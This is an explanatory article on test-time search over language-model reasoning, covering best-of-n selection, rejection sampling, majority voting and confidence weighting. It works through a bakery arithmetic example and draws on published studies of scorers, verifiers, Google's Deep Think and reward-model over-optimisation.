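# Search, voting and selection over a language model's reasoning paths: is it the agent's own deliberation?

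## What does it mean to search over reasoning paths outside the network?

Search over reasoning paths is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model. A program has the model write several pieces of reasoning, compares them and returns one answer. Researchers usually class these methods as "test-time compute", meaning computing power used while answering a question rather than during training. The procedure outwardly resembles thinking a problem over, and how far the likeness goes depends on which parts of the system write the reasoning, compare it and choose the answer.

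### From probabilities to a chain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs only a probability for each token that might come next. (A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark.) Given the text "16 minus 3 is", a decent network puts nearly all the probability on "13" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. A few lines of code then pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs. Even the simplest reply therefore depends partly on code outside the network.

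The usual way to pick is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If "First" has probability 0.6 and "The" has 0.4, the code picks "First" in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature, written T, changes the odds. The code divides the network's raw score for each token, z, by T before it turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

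At T = 1 the probabilities in the example stay at 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the likelier token approaches 1. At any ordinary setting, two runs on the same question can diverge at any token. They then tend to diverge further because the network computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, so one early word can commit a run to a different method.

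Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A chain, short for "chain of thought", is one sampled run of this reasoning that ends in an answer.

### Eighteen or twenty-six

Suppose a bakery makes 16 loaves, gives 3 to its staff, keeps 4 for its own café and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does it take in? It sells 9 loaves, so the right answer is 18 dollars. Suppose also that a network given this problem can write only ten different reasoning chains in reply. A real network could write astronomically many, but ten are enough for this example.

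| Chain | Working | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 0.15 |
| B | 3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 7 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 0.15 |
| C | 16 × 2 = 32; 7 × 2 = 14; 32 − 14 = 18 | 18 | 0.10 |
| D | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | 26 | 0.30 |
| E to J | six other mistakes | six different wrong answers | 0.05 each |

The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and everything written before it. The same rule applies to whole lines. Suppose chains A and D both open with the line 16 − 3 = 13, and the network gives that line a probability of 0.45. After it, the network subtracts the café's loaves one time in three and goes straight to the price two times in three. Chain A then has a probability of 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.15, and chain D has a probability of 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30.

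Chain D is the most probable single chain, but it is wrong because it leaves out the café. The correct answer, 18, is still the most probable one, because three chains reach it and their probabilities add up to 0.40. A chain drawn at random gives 18 four times in ten. The most obvious way to get the network's best guess is to turn the randomness off and take the most probable line at every step, but this does worse, because the network then writes chain D every time.

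Drawing more chains gives a program something to work with, but it settles nothing until the program has a way of choosing among them.

### The outer loop

An outer loop runs the search. It is ordinary code that calls the network repeatedly and chooses among the resulting reasoning chains. It has a generator, a scorer and a selection rule. The generator, which is the network and its sampling code, produces candidates, which are whole or partial chains that the loop may keep or discard. The scorer gives each candidate a value, and the selection rule uses these values to choose, for example by taking the candidate with the highest value.

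Some scorers are much more trustworthy than others. A set of tests can score a computer program, and a proof checker can score a formal proof. The bakery problem has neither, so the loop would have to use a second model to grade the working, or give the same network a new instruction, such as "here is a solution, judge whether it is right".

*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) makes the same division between the model's work and the "control program". On the model's side, Li distinguishes three roles: a policy that proposes steps, a value function that rates them, and a transition model that predicts where a step leads. A developer assigns these roles mainly by prompting, so one network may well fill several of them, for example by writing the chains and then grading them.

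Li describes the tasks in terms of Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. In written reasoning, the state is the problem plus the reasoning written so far, an action is one more thought, and the transition appends that thought to the text. Li classes such actions as reversible, unlike moves in a goal-directed conversation with another person. A bad line changes nothing in the world, so the loop can go back to "16 − 3 = 13" and have the network write a different continuation.

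In Li's scheme, a reasoning task gives a reward of 1 if the final result matches the known correct answer. That works on a benchmark, but when a user asks a question whose answer isn't known, a scorer has to estimate whether the result is correct, and it can be wrong. Li also separates outcome rewards, which arrive at the end, from process rewards, which arrive along the way. A loop that judges only finished chains needs outcome scores, while a loop that intervenes halfway needs some estimate of how well an unfinished chain is going.

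Five methods recur in this literature. Best-of-n samples n complete chains and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling discards each chain that fails a test, until one or more pass. In self-consistency, the loop samples several chains and returns the most common answer, using a vote instead of a score for each chain. In beam search over thoughts, the loop extends several partial chains and keeps only the best few at each step. Tree search also explores partial chains, but the loop uses scores to choose which branch to extend, abandon or return to.

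"Search" describes all five only loosely. Li's survey focuses on methods that treat a task as a sequence of decisions, and it classes self-consistency as a component that such methods can include. It also cautions that many published systems differ from the textbook algorithms they build on, so an algorithm's name is weak evidence of what a system's code does.

Searching outside the network doesn't change its weights, and one call affects the next only if the loop copies text between them. In plain best-of-n, the loop copies nothing. The network might write ten chains in ten separate runs, each without access to the others. Any comparison between the chains happens in the scorer and the selection rule.

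### Deep Think and present use

Google sells a product of this general kind called Deep Think, a slower mode of its Gemini models. Subscribers to its most expensive plan got access in August 2025. Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, says the mode lets Gemini "generate many ideas at once and consider them simultaneously", and revise or combine them before it arrives at the best answer. The post compares this to the way people explore different angles, weigh possible solutions and refine a final answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says in more technical terms that the model uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once".

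A stronger version had already reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that it explored and combined several possible solutions rather than following a single chain of thought. The Olympiad's coordinators graded and confirmed the answers. Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the system or its processes, so the description of the method comes only from Google.

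The mode has remained available since. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits its benchmark results to "advanced parallel reasoning", but the post reports no run with that feature switched off, so it does not show that the feature caused the results. Google upgraded the mode in February 2026 and opened it to outside developers for the first time, through an early-access programme (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*). The product page for the current version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists uses and scores but does not describe the method. On its help pages, Google calls the mode experimental and warns that a reply may take a few minutes. By June 2026 Google also listed it among the features that use up a subscriber's allowance faster, which would fit with each question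 starting many runs.

Google has published almost none of the details needed to apply the earlier definitions to Deep Think. The launch post and the model card's description do not give the number of chains, a scorer or a selection rule. They also leave unclear whether the parallel chains run separately or have access to one another's text, although the word "combining" suggests that they are brought together at some point. If they are, the final answer may match no single chain, and Deep Think would not be best-of-n. Google also does not explain whether a separate program makes the selection or the network does so as it writes. According to the launch post, Google used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage the model to use these extended reasoning paths, so the network is probably not an off-the-shelf model with a loop added later.

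OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* called Deep Think Google's first publicly available "multi-agent model". Google's launch post consistently describes a single Gemini that has many ideas. Both descriptions fit the published facts, but they imply different numbers of thinkers.

For a loop whose workings are public one can look at Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google built on top of Deep Think. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, lay out its steps:

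1. A generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A verifier, working in ordinary language rather than formal logic, looks for flaws.
3. If the verifier finds the solution correct, the loop returns it.
4. If the solution needs minor fixes, a reviser repairs it and the loop submits it to the verifier again.
5. If the flaw is critical, the loop throws the candidate away and the generator starts afresh.

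This is rejection sampling with an added repair step. The agent can also report that it has failed, which Luong and Mirrokni say made researchers' work more efficient. On a set of doctoral-level exercises internal to Google, graded by human experts, Aletheia scored roughly 46% and used less computing power than Deep Think alone, which scored about 38% at best. The gap suggests that checking and restarting add something beyond longer reasoning, but Aletheia also has web search, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. The outer loop is simple, but its generator is Deep Think, whose own process Google has not described.

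Selection also affects how models are measured. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, Google DeepMind's model card gives the subscriber version of Deep Think 60.7%, computed as "pass@1", a single attempt. It lists scores from the testing site MathArena of 16.7% to 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, labeled "best of 32". One attempt by Deep Think may contain any number of parallel lines of reasoning, which count as a single attempt because they end in a single reply, so the labels don't show that Deep Think won with one try against 32. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* keeps pass@1 as its default for the later version.

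That is a bookkeeping convention, and it makes sense for a buyer who cares about the reply. It also sets a boundary around the thing that answers. If the boundary contains only the network, there were many attempts, and other software discarded most of them. If it contains both the network and the loop, there was one attempt that included a good deal of consideration, if "consideration" is the right word for what a scorer and a selection rule do. The bakery problem raises the same puzzle in a case where every step is visible. A loop samples ten chains, a scorer gives each one a number, and a line of code discards nine and returns the remaining one, whose answer is 18. Has an agent weighed ten lines of thought, or has a program filtered ten outputs?

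## What does picking the best of several finished attempts add?

Best-of-n is the simplest version of that filter. It generates n finished chains and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling instead keeps the first chain that reaches a pass mark. Best-of-n always returns something, even if all n chains are bad. Rejection sampling may finish after one chain, but if no chain passes, it runs until it reaches its compute limit. The names overlap in the literature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, while *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the pass-mark version "rewind-and-repeat".

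### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a test for the bakery problem passes a chain only if its answer is 18. A draw passes with probability 0.4, so the loop needs 2.5 draws on average. Chains A, B and C had probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 before the test, and have 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 once the failures are removed. Beirami and colleagues give the general rule that if a draw passes with probability w, the loop returns each passing chain with its original probability divided by w and needs 1/w draws on average. The result is the network's own distribution conditional on passing the test. The test does not influence which of the passing chains comes out, so chain C is two thirds as likely as chain A both before and after the filter.

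Best-of-n interferes more, because a chain with a middling score loses to any better one in the same batch. For a given chain y, let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability Fⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. The loop therefore returns y with probability

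Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

assuming that no two chains tie.

How far does this move the output from what the network would have written alone? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the outputs that the new procedure returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To find the value for best-of-n, imagine every possible chain laid along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each covering a stretch as long as its probability. One draw from the network is a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n random points. The rightmost point has density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at position v, while a single random point has density 1 everywhere, so the divergence between them is

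∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n−1)/n

The loop returns a chain rather than a point, and grouping all the points in one chain's stretch cannot raise the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound. Many earlier papers had used it as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues show that this is accurate only when the network is unlikely to write the same output twice in a batch. The bound is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. It grows with the logarithm of n, so generating ten times as many chains raises it by about 2.3 nats.

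The bound holds for every scorer, including a useless one. It limits how far selection can move the output, but doesn't show whether selection moves it towards the right answer.

### A perfect scorer and a bad one

With a perfect scorer, best-of-n fails on the bakery problem only if all n chains are wrong, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.87 at n = 4.

Now suppose the scorer gives higher marks to shorter working. Chain D, the one that forgets the café, has two steps, while A, B and C have three. Suppose also that the six odd mistakes all run longer than that. The loop then returns 26 whenever D is in the batch, and it returns 18 only if D is absent and at least one of A, B and C is present. The chance of a batch without D is 0.7ⁿ, and the chance of a batch with nothing but odd mistakes is 0.3ⁿ, so the loop succeeds with probability 0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. (This is the formula for Fⁿ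 − (F⁻)ⁿ again, with the three correct chains treated as one outcome.)

| Chains drawn | At least one is right | Bad scorer returns 18 | No right chain in the batch | Right chain present, wrong one returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The last two columns show two kinds of failure. A search error means that no chain reached a right answer, and a scoring error means that at least one did but the loop returned a wrong answer instead. Drawing more chains reduces search errors, but with this scorer almost every search error avoided becomes a scoring error, and the loop ends up doing far worse than a single draw. Both scorers do roughly the same amount of selecting. At n = 4, the perfect one moves the output distribution by about 0.48 nats and the bad one by about 0.55.

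On real tasks it is hard to tell which kind of error has occurred, because nobody can list every answer the network might give. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) avoids this problem by using logic puzzles with at most 2,048 possible answers each, such as finding a seating order that satisfies several clues. Stambler's program shows a language model a completed answer, asks whether it is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. He scored every possible answer to 51 puzzles with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the highest-scoring answer was right on only 21 of them. The other 30 are scoring errors, which more search could not fix. Search was still well worth doing, because the starting answers, each the best of a short list, were right on only 2 of the 51. Stambler's program edits answers instead of sampling fresh chains, but his warning also applies to best-of-n. More search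 can reduce the number of correct answers even though it never lowers the score of the answer it returns.

### Coverage, or what the network can supply

Coverage is the probability that at least one of n sampled chains is correct, which is the second column of the table. The study that made the idea prominent was Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, a title that alludes to the monkeys who would eventually type Shakespeare. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. To estimate coverage at k samples without rerunning everything, they drew N samples once, counted the C correct ones, and worked out the chance that k of the N, picked at random, would include a correct one:

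1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

They then averaged this over the problems. For a single problem, coverage climbs as quickly as 1 − 0.6ⁿ does in the bakery case. Over a mixed set it climbs much more slowly, because the network solves some problems half the time and others once in a thousand tries. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c at k samples often fits log c ≈ a·kᵇ, and for several models it rose almost linearly with log k.

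Some of the gains were large. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, an open model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. But selection can't help when every attempt is wrong, and the older Pythia models solved none of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

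High coverage can overstate a model's ability. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every string some probability will reach full coverage with unlimited samples. On mathematics problems, they also judged samples only by their final answers. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and presumably some of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The researchers also read 105 chains in which a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the recorded answer to school-level problems, and they judged the reasoning valid in 96. Three of the other nine were for a problem whose recorded answer was wrong.

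So the right chains were usually right for good reasons, and a scorer could in principle have picked them out. The scorers that Brown and colleagues tried mostly failed to do so. On MATH, coverage for the same Llama model, meaning the share of problems for which it wrote at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over that range, the largest improvement in the share of problems for which the loop returned a correct answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%, across all the selection methods tried, including voting and a trained reward model.

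### Tests and proof checkers

That gap nearly closes where a program can check the answer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so the loop can draw thousands of attempts and return any that passes. An invalid proof won't pass because it is well written, but the formal statement may still fail to capture the question that someone wanted answered.

Unit tests are less reliable. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what a developer expected, and Brown and colleagues found errors in both directions. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code when run again. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that leaves the order to chance passes on some runs and fails on others. For 35 of 122 problems in the competitive programming set,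 the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the test accepts only one. The researchers point out that repeated sampling then partly means generating programs until one happens to produce the output the test expects.

### Trained scorers, and what happens when n grows

Most questions come with neither tests nor a proof checker. The early approach to these was to train a second network as the scorer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school problems much like the bakery one, known as GSM8K. They trained a generator briefly on the worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. A second network, the verifier, learned from these labels to output the probability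 that a solution is right. On new problems, the loop drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from making the generator 30 times larger.

The verifier's training labels depend only on the final answer, so if a chain reaches the correct answer of 18 through two mistakes that cancel out, the verifier learns from it as a good example. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this to suggest that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

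They also found that accuracy rose as the loop drew more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to larger batches being more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores extremely well. This real system shows the same pattern as the bakery table, but its turning point is about 400 instead of 2.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. They worked with reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would like better. Human judgements are expensive, so one large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. They then ran best-of-n using a proxy's scores and checked the winners against the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL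 divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and comes down again, and beyond d = α/β the loop does worse than no selection at all. They settled on this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. Since d grows so slowly with n, that is only a move from about 2.4 to 3.2. Their formula for the divergence was the one that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, but for long free-form answers, where exact repeats are rare, this should make little difference.

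Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation and connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their analysis separates two faults in a scorer, random noise and systematic error. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the highest score partly picks lucky noise. The true gain is then a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real. Picking the highest score never does harm in this case, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. The gold scores in the experiments did turn downwards, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation. A scorer that systematically gives its top marks to a certain kind of wrong answer, as the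 brevity scorer does with chain D, can produce the downturn.

The same split appears in a mathematical model by Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. They replace the language model with a simple regression they can solve on paper, and the judge with a scoring rule whose target may differ from the truth. If the target is close to the truth, drawing more samples always reduces the error. If it is far off, there is a finite best number of samples, beyond which the error grows. They also have the loop pick a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked, and find that the stricter the selection, the more accurate the judge must be for extra samples not to increase the error. Always taking the highest score is the strictest selection possible. Experiments with two small language models on GSM8K, scored by a separate judge model, also found a best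 number of samples, as predicted.

Training the scorer on more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-and-proxy design with 8,192 responses per prompt and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reaches fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that fit, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about 1.0b, and another 500-fold increase would raise it by about 0.8b.

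### The network as its own judge

A loop can also prompt the model to grade its own work instead of using a second network. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) did this at large scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The loop draws 200 solutions to a question, prompts the same model many times to judge each one correct or incorrect, and averages the verdicts into a score. The scaling experiments used 50 verdicts per solution, which can mean 10,000 grading runs for one question. If several solutions score within 0.05 of the top, the model compares them in pairs, and the loop returns the one that wins the most comparisons.

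On 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a single attempt solved one, taking the most common of 200 answers solved four, and self-grading solved eight. On 140 reasoning questions, the same methods solved 63, 75 and 97. Each result comes from a single run, and 15 problems is a small set, but the pattern held on all four benchmarks tested.

A scorer can pick out a correct answer that a count of answers would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The scorer's averaged verdict was 0.36 for the answer 1 and 0.98 for 601, so the loop returned 601. The next-highest score was 0.76, for a wrong answer.

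Larger batches also made the grading more accurate, whereas Cobbe and colleagues saw the reverse beyond 400 solutions. Zhao and colleagues measured this only on questions where at least one solution in the batch was right, after setting aside those that a vote already got right. Accuracy rose even though a larger batch gives the grader more chances to go wrong. They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a careful one that is easy to verify. The two findings are compatible because, as n grows, the loop's choice depends increasingly on the top of the score range. More sampling helps if careful, correct solutions score highest, and hurts if some plausible error does. A scorer's average accuracy over ordinary chains may be a poor guide to which will happen.

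Zhao and colleagues describe the models' ability to grade their own solutions without special prompting as remarkably weak. Grading improved when the model could compare a solution with others, since a mistake is likely where two solutions disagree. It also improved when the model rewrote the solution as a formal-looking proof before grading it.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, build the first of these ideas into the scorer, a small network that takes in all the candidates at once instead of scoring each in isolation. It estimates the probability that each candidate is correct from the generating network's internal activations at the tokens of each final answer, not from the text, and from the share of candidates that agree with that answer. To check that the gain comes from seeing the other candidates, they trained the same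 design on one candidate at a time and compared both versions with several other scorers. The full version was up to 6% more accurate than strong baselines when choosing among 64 candidates on difficult mathematics problems. Its probabilities were also better calibrated. For example, closer to 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Some of the improvement probably comes from a refined form of voting, since agreement is one of the inputs.

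### Taking the shortest chain

The brevity scorer that did badly on the bakery problem does surprisingly well in practice. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, drew five solutions to each of 400 AIME questions and returned the shortest. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, single attempts were right 85.0% of the time and the shortest of five 89.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 89.2%, and taking the longest solution gave 78.2%. The order was the same for two other models. The rule also saves compute, because the loop can stop every other run as soon as one finishes. It helped less on programming problems, where accuracy rose 2.7 points for one model and about one point for another, and fell by a fraction of a point for the third.

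Dinardi and colleagues suggest that length is related to correctness because reasoning models keep writing when they are unsure. The usual training methods spread the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so a model heading for a wrong answer can reduce the penalty per token by writing more. As evidence, they compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and counted words such as "maybe" and "wait". For DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, the longer solution used these words more often per word of text in 67% of pairs. If this explanation is right, length is a rough measure of the model's own confidence. It should then fail on problems like the bakery, where the common mistake is to skip a step and the model does so without hesitation.

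### Scoring an agent's work

Language models now carry out long tasks with tools, and best-of-n can choose among whole runs instead of chains. Scoring gets harder, because the scorer has to judge a long record of commands and results. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, looked at how a current scoring system rates such runs. They took 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, each with five recorded runs, some successful and some failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest-scoring runs was 0.049, and for 14 of the 36 tasks it was under 0.02. Zhao and colleagues' loop would treat at least half of these tasks as ties. Picking the highest score still returns a winner every time, but with gaps this small, a slight change in the wording of a run could change which one wins.

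Sun and colleagues' alternative replaces the score with a list of checks. Several model-driven roles break a run's result into separate claims, work out what the task requires, and run tests or inspect files to check each requirement. Ordinary code then turns the evidence into a verdict and ranks the runs, and a check that could not run never counts as a pass. This method picked a successful run for 80 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The scoring system picked one for 74 with the same underlying model, and for about 78 in its best published set-up. A perfect selector would have reached 86. The comparison may slightly overstate the new method's advantage, because a task counts as solved if any run tied for first place succeeded, and having only a few possible verdicts produces more ties than a decimal score.

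### Where the standard comes from

Selection adds no words to a chain. The network writes every line of the returned answer, and it might have written the same chain without the loop. The loop's contribution also looks small when measured by KL divergence. Choosing among 200 chains shifts the distribution by at most 4.3 nats, while the network may make hundreds of uncertain token choices in writing a single chain. One could argue from this that the answer belongs to the network and that the loop only selects it.

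But the AIME problem is hard to fit into that account. On its own, the network gave the answer 1 in most of its attempts and 601 in one out of 200. The user got 601 because of how a grading procedure scored that one solution. In the bakery case, the network and the batch size of eight chains stay the same, but one scorer returns 18 in 98% of batches and the other returns 26 in 94%. In both cases, the scorer sets the standard for which of the network's candidates is best.

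If deliberation involves considering reasons, we should look for it in the scorer of a best-of-n system, since plain sampling never brings two chains together. Scorers differ greatly in how they treat the reasoning. A proof checker checks every inference. A model prompted to find mistakes at least takes the reasoning as input. When the same network also wrote the chains, the candidates and the standard for judging them come from the same weights, although a developer still wrote the grading prompt and the rule for using the verdicts. The shortest-chain rule only counts tokens, and it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by four points without any part of the loop comparing one argument with another.

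## What does a vote over reasoning paths decide?

Self-consistency replaces the scorer with a vote. If aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, the loop returns the answer a with the largest count:

count(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so only the last line of each chain affects the result.

The count is an estimate of something. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the chains that lead to it:

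P(a | question) = Σ P(y | question), over every chain y that ends in a

Nobody can compute this sum for a real network, because there are too many chains. But each sampled chain is a draw from the network's own distribution, so the share of samples that end in answer a approaches P(a) as n grows.

In the bakery problem, the vote therefore converges on 18, with its total of 0.40, although the likeliest single chain says 26. Now swap the totals, so that 26 has 0.40 and 18 has 0.30, and leave the six odd mistakes as they were. If the loop breaks ties at random, its chances of returning 18 are roughly these:

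| Chains | 18 has 0.40, 26 has 0.30 | 18 has 0.30, 26 has 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With three chains, voting helps a little even in the right-hand column, because it removes some of the scattered mistakes. With large batches, voting makes the error almost certain, despite high coverage. Fewer than one in a million batches of 40 would lack a correct chain for a good scorer to find, but a vote still returns 26.

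### The results of 2022

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The bakery problem is adapted from their example about selling eggs. They compared a vote over 40 chains with the standard practice at the time, which was to take the most probable token at every step. On GSM8K, a set of school problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. The smallest model, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten chains usually gave most of the gain.

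Most of the improvement from voting came from sampling different routes to the answer rather than simply counting more answers. Wang and colleagues gave another Google model, LaMDA-137B, the worked examples in 40 different orders, had it choose the most probable token at each step, and voted on its answers. That raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting instead on 40 chains sampled from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%.

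They also tried weighting each chain's vote by the chain's probability under the network, which cut PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 59.9%. The bakery problem shows one way this can go wrong. Sampling already draws likelier chains more often, so weighting them by probability counts the probability twice, and each answer's expected weight depends on the sum of its chains' squared probabilities. That sum is 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.055 for 18 and 0.30² = 0.09 for 26, so the weighted vote converges on 26. Weighting by the average probability per token instead gave PaLM 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because the chains score about equally on that measure.

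### Do confident chains deserve more votes?

The idea of weighting came back in a more refined form. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure the network's confidence at each token from the probabilities of its k likeliest options:

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

C is high when one option dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With two options, C is about 2.3 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and about 0.7 if both are 0.5. The loop averages C over a whole chain or part of it, such as the last 2,048 tokens, and weights the chain's vote in proportion to that average. It can also discard the chains with the lowest averages before the vote.

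In the headline result, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 91.8% on the 2025 AIME with a single attempt, 97.0% with a plain vote over 512 chains, and 99.9% with the new method. The test has 30 problems, so the gain from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem. That gain came from discarding all but the most confident tenth of the chains. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 and weighted them by average confidence, the score was 97.1%. Across their 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, this kind of weighting never changed the plain vote's score by more than 0.4 points.

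Discarding the less confident chains had larger effects, both good and bad. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, keeping only the chains with the most confident endings raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few chains is risky if the model is biased towards a wrong answer.

A much broader test, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026), had eight models answer 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times each. It compared the plain vote with seven weighted ones. Six used a single signal of confidence, such as the length of the chain or the probability of the answer, and the seventh used a learned combination of all six. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a significant gain after correction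 for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain one in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Althoubi did not test methods that discard chains, and he used eight samples, far fewer than 512, so his results don't refute the 99.9% figure. But they agree with Fu and colleagues' own figures for weighting alone. If confidence is useful in voting, it is probably for deciding which chains to count.

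### Fewer errors, more alike

Althoubi's larger finding concerns models that write out long reasoning before answering. We normally learn little about reasoning itself by comparing such a model with an ordinary one, because the two also differ in size and training. The Qwen3 models avoid this problem because users can switch their reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi compared the two modes at two model sizes on all five benchmarks.

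To measure how far wrong answers coincide, he took each problem with at least two of them and calculated the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random, would match. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose five of eight chains get the bakery problem wrong, four with the answer 26 and one with 20. The index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and 26 wins the vote by four to three. If all five wrong answers had been different, the index would be 0 and the correct answer would have won with three votes.

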